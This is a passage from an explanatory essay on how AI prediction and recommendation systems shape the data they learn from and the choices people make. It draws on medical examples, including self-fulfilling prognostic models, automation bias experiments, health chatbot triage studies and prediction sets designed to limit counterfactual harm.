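A small initial error is enough to start this. Suppose the true chance of survival with ECMO is 11%, and the model estimates it from the records of 100 patients. The estimate will fall below 10% by chance about one time in three. Doctors then stop using ECMO on these patients, so no new records appear that could correct the estimate. An estimate that was too high would be corrected, because doctors would keep treating these patients and recording the results. If ECMO later improved enough to save 30% of such patients, the log would not show it. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the model's own forecasts now determine which outcomes are missing.

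*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This works only if some doctors ignored the model and the log records which ones did.

### Accurate after deployment, and worse for patients

A hospital that monitored its model's accuracy might not notice that the model was harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they are expected to die sooner, even though their tumours respond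 better to radiotherapy.

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that half the patients have one kind of tumour and half have the other. It gives the share who survive six months and the model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half.

| Policy | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All patients | AUC |
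|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

Survival falls by 10 percentage points, but the model looks better than before because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups, raising the model's AUC.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with two groups of patients. The AUC holds up or rises, while patients fare worse, if four conditions are met:

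- Everyone used to get the treatment.
- The new policy withholds it from the group with the poorer forecast.
- The treatment helps that group and does not make the other group's outcomes worse.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

How accurate the model was on old records makes no difference to the result. In other circumstances a rising AUC is good news, as their results show:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
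|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Another check is *calibration*, which means that the predicted percentages match what happens. At first this reveals the problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But refitting removes the discrepancy. The new model predicts 20%, these patients still get no radiotherapy, and 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the policy based on it has changed no group's outcomes. A refitted model can pass this test because the baseline already includes the harm.

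The paper uses no patient data, so it does not show how often this happens. But its simulations produce harmful policies with a higher AUC even without extreme treatment effects. Doctors already use forecasts in a similar way. In small cell lung cancer, for example, prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

Accuracy can also fall because a model is working. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm. If developers refit the model without recording the treatment, it will rate these patients as low-risk and may stop issuing the warnings that protected them.

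### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once the model is in use. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a record $Z$, then repeated retraining means choosing

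$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible value of

$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

its loss on the data that it produces itself. A stable model only has to beat its rivals on its own data, and those rivals would have produced different data.

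Their example of a biased coin can be retold with patients. Half the patients have a favourable sign ($x = +1$) and half an unfavourable one ($x = -1$). The model predicts a chance of recovery of $0.5 + \theta x$, and the actual chance is

$$0.5 + \mu x + k\theta x,$$

where $\mu$ is the difference the sign makes by itself and $k$ is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, perhaps because staff give more attention to patients they expect to recover. Take $\mu = 0.2$ and $k = 0.25$. Without any forecasts, 30% of patients with the unfavourable sign recover. A model fitted to those records predicts 30%, and using it lowers the actual figure to 25%. The next version predicts 25%, which lowers the figure to about 24%. Retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-k)$, where the model predicts 23.3% and exactly 23.3% recover.

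The performatively optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2k)$. It predicts a 10% chance of recovery for these patients, and 20% recover. Its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.170 compared with 0.179) because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Patients with the favourable sign gain as much as the others lose. For patients with the unfavourable sign, the stable model is worse than no model, and the optimal one is worse still. "Optimal" refers to the developer's loss function, and if that function measures only prediction error, it does not account for whether patients get better. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that developers could instead choose a loss that rewards good outcomes.

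Even by the developer's own standard, retraining can end badly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which each refit multiplies the parameter $\theta$ by a factor $r$, which grows with the model's influence on the data. If $r$ is below 1, retraining settles at $\theta = 0$. The model's actual loss is proportional to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - r\right)\theta^2.$$

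When $r$ is between ½ and 1, this is negative for every $\theta$ except 0, so retraining settles on the worst model available. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how different models would shift the data, then choosing a model with those shifts in mind.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on data its predictions have influenced converges to a stable model close to the optimum, if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that stable models are easier to find and certify than optimal ones, so researchers often use stability as a substitute for optimality. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data often change abruptly in practice, because decision-makers act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

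The pneumonia model would have had such a threshold. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die if the hospital admits them and 25% die if it sends them home, and that the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 10%. The first model predicts 5%, so these patients go home and 25% die. The refitted model predicts 25%, so the hospital admits them and 5% die. The third model predicts 5% again. No prediction can be accurate, because any prediction below 10% leads to a death rate of 25% and any other leads to one of 5%. The cycle therefore never ends if developers always fit the model to the latest records.

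Perdomo proves that predictions can match outcomes on average even here, if the system can randomise. It could predict 9.9% for a random quarter of these patients and 10.1% for the rest. The hospital would then send that quarter home, and 10% of the whole group would die, which matches both predictions to the nearest percentage point. That death rate is twice what it would have been if the hospital had admitted everyone.

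### When choices look like preferences

Many systems do not log how people fared, only what they picked. Suppose a service shows options A and B to 100 people, and 60 pick A and 40 pick B. Option C would suit nearly all of them better, but the service never shows it. A standard model of choice gives each option a value $u$ and assumes that people pick options in proportion to $e^u$. The probability of this log is then proportional to

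$$\left(\frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}\right)^{40}.$$

The best fit is $u_A - u_B = \ln(60/40) \approx 0.4$. The formula does not include C's value, so even a million more choices between A and B would not help estimate it. A cruder system that ranks options by how often people picked them would do worse, because it would treat the absence of picks for C as a sign that nobody wants it.

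Adding the same amount to $u_A$ and $u_B$ also leaves the formula unchanged, so you cannot tell from the log whether A and B are any better than nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, the 60–40 split could come from values of −1 for A and −1.4 for B, or from +3 and +2.6. In the first case, if people judge the options correctly, 62% would have declined both had the menu included "none of these". If the menu had also included C, worth +2, 82% would have picked C. A developer who concluded from the log that most users like A would be wrong in this case, because users chose A more often only as the less harmful of two harmful options.

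People may also accept something that does not suit them because changing it takes effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model users of generative AI who can either accept its standard output or spend time explaining what they want. Those with fairly common tastes accept the standard output, although it does not quite suit them. If developers train the next version on the results, its output becomes more uniform, and steering it towards an unusual taste takes more work. Users can slow this process by making that effort or by leaving, and in some versions of the model variety falls and recovers in cycles. The model covers tasks such as writing, where the output works and users differ only in taste, so the loss is mostly of variety. Accepting medical or financial advice for the same reason could do more damage.

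Castro and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation of recommender systems by Chaney and colleagues. In it, training a system on the results of its own earlier recommendations could make users' behaviour more alike. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how strong the effect is in any real service.

The remedy is *exploration*, or deliberately showing some people options that the system would not otherwise recommend. Suppose A has ten untested alternatives. One is better than A by 3 units per person, and the other nine are worse by 1. The developers try each on 50 randomly chosen users, so 450 people lose 1 unit and 50 gain 3, for a net loss of 300. If individual results have a standard deviation of 5, each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the good option will almost certainly stand out. Every later user then gains 3 units, and the first 100 of them make up for the loss.

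Overall, the gains are much larger than the losses, but the 450 people who received worse options don't benefit unless they return. This hardly matters for songs. For drugs, a bad option could do someone far more than 1 unit of harm, and exploration needs the protections of a clinical trial, including consent and a rule for stopping early.

### Harm that never reaches the log

Exploration cannot help if the log omits the harm. Suppose 1,000 people follow one piece of advice and it harms 100 of them, of whom 80 stop using the service. The log then shows 20 harmed users out of 920, or 2.2%. Another piece of advice harms 50 people in 1,000, but they all stay and complain, so the log shows 5%. A system refitted to this log would favour the first piece of advice, which harms twice as many people.

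With chatbots, the advice and its consequences usually end up in different places. *The invisible risks of AI-generated health information*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, argues that this hides harm from the doctors, researchers and regulators who could otherwise correct it. According to Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*, the paper warns that harmful advice leaves no record outside the platform and there is nowhere to report it. OpenAI says over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

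*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

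According to the case report, the man had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. News reports such as Digital Trends' go further and say that ChatGPT told him to make the swap. The doctors never had access to the conversation and say they will never know for certain what it contained. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

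Independent en Español reports that the missing ChatGPT conversation made it harder to know how to treat the man. The case report gives only limited support for this. His doctors suspected bromide from his blood tests and advice from poison control, and he told them about ChatGPT later, as he improved. The conversation's absence matters more for preventing similar cases. The doctors knew what had happened to him but not what ChatGPT had told him. OpenAI might have had the conversation on its servers, but it had no routine way to learn what happened afterward. Nobody could check whether the chatbot had made a mistake or the man had misunderstood a correct answer about cleaning, and these problems would need different fixes.

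Other cases leave even less evidence of harm. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its authors searched for a gallstone diet after an emergency room visit. Google's AI summary described a diet that would supposedly clear the gallstones, citing a Mayo Clinic article that actually called the remedy ineffective and risky. Someone who believed the summary and closed the page might leave the same log as someone it had helped. A system that trains on approval might even count the misled user's search as a success.

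Surveys can detect some harms that logs don't record. CTV News' *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* describes a survey in which people who followed health advice from AI were five times more likely to report a bad reaction or other negative effect on their health. This is weak evidence that the advice was the cause, because people in poor health may both ask for more advice and have more bad reactions. The *Nature Health* paper proposes that companies let users share their health conversations with clinicians and build ways to report and investigate bad advice. Kaicheng Yang of Binghamton University, a co-author, also wants independent monitoring because he doubts that companies will look for such harm on their own.

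### When the loop corrects mistakes

Feedback loops often work well. If a navigation app sends too many drivers down one road, it can measure the delay within minutes and send the next drivers another way. This works because the app can observe the outcome quickly and trace it to the recommendation that caused it.

A system that lacks any of these may not correct itself. The ECMO model never receives data on how the excluded patients would have done. If a drug's harm takes six months to appear and developers refit the model every week, they will release about 26 versions before they see the first harm.

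In the pneumonia example, the hospital observes the deaths promptly, but its records don't show where each patient received care, so the model cannot connect the deaths to the decision to send patients home. Adding that one column would stop the cycle, because after the first round developers could compare a 25% death rate at home with 5% in hospital. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model, so that an apparent loss of accuracy is easier to interpret.

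Comparing one period with the next can still mislead if something else changed in between. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

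## Whether the user's choice prevents the harm

A system that ranks a harmful option first does no damage if every user rejects that option. How often users can reject it depends on what other options they have, how the system presents the options and what the users know.

### What choosing can and cannot change

Give the outside option a value of 0, so that a negative value means harm. If a menu has $k$ options worth $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and the user is free to decline, the best possible result is

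$$\max(0, v_1, \dots, v_k).$$

However carefully users choose, they cannot do better than this. How close they come depends on how well their picks match the true values. If a user takes option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and never declines, the expected result is

$$\sum_i p_i v_i = \bar v + \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)(v_i - \bar v).$$

The first term, $\bar v$, is the average value of the options on the menu, which is what a random pick would give on average. The second is what the user's selection adds. It is positive if the user tends to pick the better options, zero if the picks are unrelated to the true values, and negative if misleading scores lead the user to pick the worse ones.

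Suppose the system recommends three treatments that are each worth −0.5. Every $v_i$ equals the average, so the second term is zero whatever the user does. An expert and a careless reader both lose 0.5 if they choose any of the treatments, and they can avoid the loss only by declining all three. A user who declines 40% of the time has an average loss of 0.3.

If one treatment is worth +0.5 and the other two −0.5, a random pick loses 0.17 on average. A user who finds the good treatment with probability $q$ can expect

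$$0.5q - 0.5(1-q) = q - 0.5,$$

and therefore has to find it at least half the time to break even. A guess finds it a third of the time. The requirement is stricter when the harm is larger. If a good option gains $g$ and a bad one loses $l$, the user breaks even at $q = l/(g+l)$, which is 80% for a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 2.

A user can improve on the ranking only by knowing something it doesn't already reflect. For example, a patient who remembers that one of the harmful drugs made them ill can rule it out, and tossing a coin between the other two then breaks even on average.

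Users usually know their own preferences best, so their choice is a fairly good safeguard when the system is wrong about what they want. It is a poor safeguard when the system is wrong about what a treatment does. If a drug causes drowsiness, and is worth +0.5 to people who don't mind that and −0.5 to people who do, patients who hear about the drowsiness will mostly choose well. But if the drug damages the liver without noticeable symptoms, knowing their own preferences won't help patients detect the harm.

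### Order, defaults and missing options

The order of the menu can affect the result even if its contents stay the same. Suppose 60% of users take the first treatment on the list, 25% the second and 15% the third, whatever they are. The menu with one good treatment is then worth +0.10 on average if the good one comes first and −0.35 if it comes last. An optimiser puts the treatment with the highest estimate first, and that treatment may be a harmful one with a chance overestimate.

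A default is an option that takes effect unless the user changes it. Suppose 70% of users keep the default and the rest pick one of the three treatments at random:

| Default | Average result |
|---|---|
| The good treatment | +0.30 |
| No treatment | −0.05 |
| A harmful treatment | −0.40 |

Users have the same four options in each row, so the argument that they were free to change the setting applies to the first design as much as to the third.

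With some effort, users can overcome a badly ordered list or a bad default, but they cannot choose a treatment the system leaves out. If the good treatment is missing, the best they can do is decline, and if the screen has no "none of these" button, some will assume they have to pick something. The menu gives no sign that anything is missing, so a user would have to learn about the treatment somewhere else, for example from a doctor.

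These numbers are invented, but psychologists have measured how presentation affects choices. Vicente and Matute (2026) review some of this work in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. People rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. Physicians were more likely to choose surgery when they saw survival rates than when they saw the equivalent death rates.

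### When people can see that the advice is wrong

A suggested answer works rather like a default, because the user can accept it without further thought. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) measured the effect of such suggestions on a task that people could do well alone. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease according to which colour was more common. After practising, they classified 60 images. Some participants saw a label above each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The label was correct for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

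In the second of three experiments, with 199 participants, those who saw the labels misclassified 35% of the ten images, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. The labels therefore changed about 29% of decisions about images that nearly everyone could read. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence.

Everyone then classified more images without labels. People who had seen the labels still got 18% of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 5% for people who had not. They also leaned slightly towards the system's mistake on new images that were half dark and half light, which had no correct answer.

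Doing the task without labels first did not protect participants. In the third experiment, one group misclassified 7% of the critical images without labels, then 37% once the labels appeared. The group that did the task in the opposite order misclassified 37% with the labels and 33% after they were removed. About 81% of participants had noticed that the system made mistakes.

In the second experiment, participants rejected about two-thirds of the wrong labels, so their choices prevented most of the errors that a fully automatic system would have made. But people without labels would have made very few errors on these images. Participants who saw the labels were nearly six times as likely to get the images wrong, even though they made the final decision.

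The inherited bias also makes users' decisions without the system worse. A hospital that switched such a system off to measure its damage would see the error rate fall from 35% to 18% and estimate the damage at 17 percentage points. Comparing the 35% with the error rate of people who never saw the labels gives 29 points.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly use biased AI systems become more biased in a range of tasks, including one with a widely used image generator. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

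The tissue experiments probably overstate the harm in a real clinic. The participants weren't doctors, no patient depended on them, and they had little reason to check every image against its label. People working alone were also nearly perfect on the images that the system labelled correctly, so its advice could hardly help. A real system might prevent other errors that outweigh the ones it causes.

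### Whether a warning helps

In their later study, Vicente and Matute repeated the task and varied what participants read about the system beforehand. The table gives the error rates on the images that the system always got wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read | With the system | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
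| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer errors than students who read nothing about accuracy, and a general warning cut errors by almost half. In the third, the same general warning made almost no difference while the system was giving advice.

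Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias in the third experiment. They base this on the phase without advice, in which the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the system, while the unwarned group did clearly worse. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that the warning reduced the bias.

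The participants' estimates suggest why a warning might do so little. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors. Their average estimate of the system's error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%, so most of them already knew roughly what the warning could have taught them. Knowing the error rate doesn't tell a user which recommendations are wrong. A user who can't check individual cases and has no better source would be right to follow all the advice, even though 17% of it is wrong. A warning can help only if it makes people look at the evidence and the evidence would reveal the mistake. Participants could see the right answer by looking carefully at the tissue, but users can seldom see a drug's side effects that way.

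### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of the advice may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries each of calls to an invented crisis line, every one about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Any harm would fall on the man, so his protection depended on the participant's choice.

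One group got no advice. The others got advice from either an unbiased language model or a biased one, which recommended the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers created the bias by training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short sentences. Some participants received an instruction to call for police or medical help. Others saw only a flag for risk of violence, which appeared when the instruction would have been to call the police.

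Without advice, neither clinicians nor lay people treated the men detectably differently by race or religion. With biased instructions, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary did not mention. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men. The ratios for lay people were 1.55 and 1.72, and clinical training gave no visible protection against the biased instructions.

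With biased flags, the differences by race and religion were no longer detectable, but the estimates are imprecise, so the differences may have persisted. For clinicians' treatment of African-American men, the ratio with flags was 1.12, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions.

The effect of wording is clearer in how closely people followed the advice. The next table shows how much a recommendation or flag multiplied the odds that a participant would call the police. A value of 1 means no influence:

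| Participants | Model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Lay people | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Lay people largely ignored the flags from both models. This protected the men from biased advice but would also have made sound advice useless. Clinicians gave some weight to flags from the unbiased model and none to flags from the biased one, which is what a designer would want. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. The difference between clinicians' responses to the two models is also uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap.

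Hammaad Adam, the study's lead author and then a doctoral student at MIT, offered the explanation in an MIT article that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves (Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*). He thought the same might apply to hiring, where software could flag an applicant's possible lack of experience instead of telling the employer to reject them. The experiment did not test this, and an employer who knows nothing else about the applicant might treat such a flag as a reason for rejection anyway.

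The finding that people were unbiased without advice may not hold outside the experiment. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, voice or photograph might have brought out prejudices that a written statement did not.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Chatbots give users more to do, because users have to describe the problem before they get any options to choose from. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage this. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a health website such as the National Health Service's.

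Participants read scenarios about a person with symptoms, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the chatbots without any user:

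| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On average, access to a chatbot had no detectable effect on how well people chose the level of care, but it made them worse at naming a relevant condition. People who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

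Some of the chatbots' knowledge never reached users, so it could not inform their choices. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the chatbot. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those added more later. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

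Users also did little better than chance when choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' judgement added less than 5 percentage points. In the earlier example with one good treatment out of three, a guess succeeds 33% of the time and the user needs 50% to break even. Naming the wrong condition isn't the same as taking a harmful treatment, but an improvement of this size would not be enough in that example.

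Users could not have prevented every failure by being more careful. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two people who told a chatbot about very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and got opposite advice. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that the choice of adjective might matter. A few users did catch mistakes, and one held back some information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

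Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios poorly predicted how real people did. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users would therefore overestimate how well people can use its advice.

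The scenarios were made up, and people may describe their own symptoms better than symptoms they have read about. Ethan Goh of Stanford University, who was not one of the researchers, raised this point in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

### Whether newer chatbots have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. OpenAI, citing internal data, told CNA that its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study. A co-author of the study, a general practitioner, replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

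Tests on written cases, without users, support both positions to some extent:

- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, put 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.
- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies.
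- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six leading models 60 published cases from an earlier study, and 81.8% of their answers were in the acceptable range. The form of the answer mattered. When the researchers reworded the cases in more natural language, the models scored 84.4% if they had to reply with a single letter and 78.7% if they could reply freely.

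The cases and scoring rules differ, so these percentages don't show which system is best. The last result matters for advice to the public because people usually get free text. In that study, the models' errors also shifted towards too little urgency when a naturally worded description gave few details. Many of Bean's participants wrote descriptions with few details.

A user's situation can also distort the options they are offered. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the tool's recommendation in borderline cases was much more likely to change if the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A patient who consults a chatbot because their family isn't taking them seriously may therefore get advice that reflects the family's opinion.

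Better models would show people the right answer more often, but these tests cannot measure whether people would then choose it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) does involve users. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that guided people step by step in preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe.

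These structured steps might solve the problem of missing information, since users no longer have to guess which facts matter. But feeling prepared is not evidence of a better decision, and every group in the study used a chatbot, so it can't compare them with people who didn't use one. According to Newsmax, the Oxford-led team plans to repeat its own experiment over time and in other countries, which would test more directly whether newer models help people decide.

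### When people reject good advice

A user who distrusts a system avoids some of its bad advice and misses some of its good advice. Let $b$ be the share of recommendations that are worse than what the user would have done alone, $L$ the loss from following one of these, and $G$ the gain from following one of the others. If users follow good advice with probability $f_g$ and bad advice with probability $f_b$, the average effect of having the system is

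$$(1-b)\,f_g\,G - b\,f_b\,L.$$

Suppose 20% of recommendations are bad, following a bad one costs 3 units and following a good one gains 1:

| Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | +0.2 |
| Half the time | Half the time | +0.1 |
| Always | Half the time | +0.5 |
| Half the time | Always | −0.2 |

The second row shows that general distrust halves the benefit of a useful system. It would also halve the harm from a bad one, but could not turn that harm into a benefit. Being free to refuse helps users only if they refuse bad advice more often than good advice.

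Some evidence suggests that trained people reject AI advice too often. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI system alone did better than either group. They cite another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both. Vicente and Matute note that, in some studies, people who see a system fail early on are less likely to follow it, which helps when the advice is bad but can make them too reluctant to use the system. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis which found that explaining the system's reasoning, an obvious remedy, had no significant effect on how well people and AI systems perform together.

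Many people already ignore health advice from chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Only 48% of those users followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines, health websites or forums, but just 19% checked it against another source. The sample is small and the survey doesn't show whether the advice was good, but people who seldom check are unlikely to be rejecting only the bad advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, reports that people say they would follow a chatbot less readily than a physician, although most of this evidence is about intentions, not behaviour.

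Some people use good advice very well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with access to a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students probably know better than most people what to tell a chatbot and how to read its answer, which may explain why they gained so much more than Bean's participants.

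The largest gain was on a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. With the model, 85.3% of students diagnosed it correctly, and without the model none did. The students needed advice most on this case, but if the model had confidently named the wrong disease, they would have had little knowledge to help them reject it.

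## Designing menus that limit harm

If users often fail to reject bad advice, as in the tissue experiments, designers can change what the system offers. They can shorten the menu, leave it empty or vary the help from case to case.

### Right alone, wrong with help

*Counterfactual harm* occurs when a person who would have decided correctly alone decides wrongly because of the system. The outside option here is the person's own unaided judgement. An average accuracy figure can hide this kind of harm, because

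$$\text{change in accuracy} = P(\text{wrong alone, right with help}) - P(\text{right alone, wrong with help}).$$

If a system corrects 10 of every 100 decisions a doctor makes and turns 4 correct ones into mistakes, accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, but 4 patients are worse off than they would have been without the system.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to keep the share of spoiled decisions below a limit the designer chooses. Their systems narrow the possible answers to a *prediction set*, and the user has to pick from it. A classifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The set contains the answer with the highest score and every other answer that scores at least $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number the designer sets. The set has one answer when $\lambda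 = 0$, so the machine decides, and all the answers when $\lambda = 1$, so the person decides alone.

Suppose a blurred photograph of a cat gets scores of 0.55 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat" and 0.08 for "bear". With $\lambda = 0.8$, the set contains "dog" and "cat". With $\lambda = 0.5$, it contains only "dog", so someone who would have recognised the cat can no longer choose the right label.

Straitouri and colleagues deliberately restrict people to a set of options so that good results do not depend on users knowing when to trust the machine. But if the set leaves out the right answer, users can only choose a wrong one.

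### Estimating harm before anyone uses the system

Nobody can observe how the same person would answer the same case both with and without a prediction set. Straitouri and colleagues address this problem with an assumption called *counterfactual monotonicity*: if a set contains the right answer, removing wrong answers from it never turns a person's correct decision into a wrong one. Under this assumption, a system can cause a person to get a case wrong that they would have got right unaided only by leaving out the right answer. A hospital could therefore estimate the harm from records of unaided decisions, by running the classifier on each case and counting how often the doctor was right but the set would have omitted the right answer.

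An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues compares how well people decided with the system to how well they would have decided alone. To measure harm in that sense, a hospital would have to deploy the system, which might harm patients.

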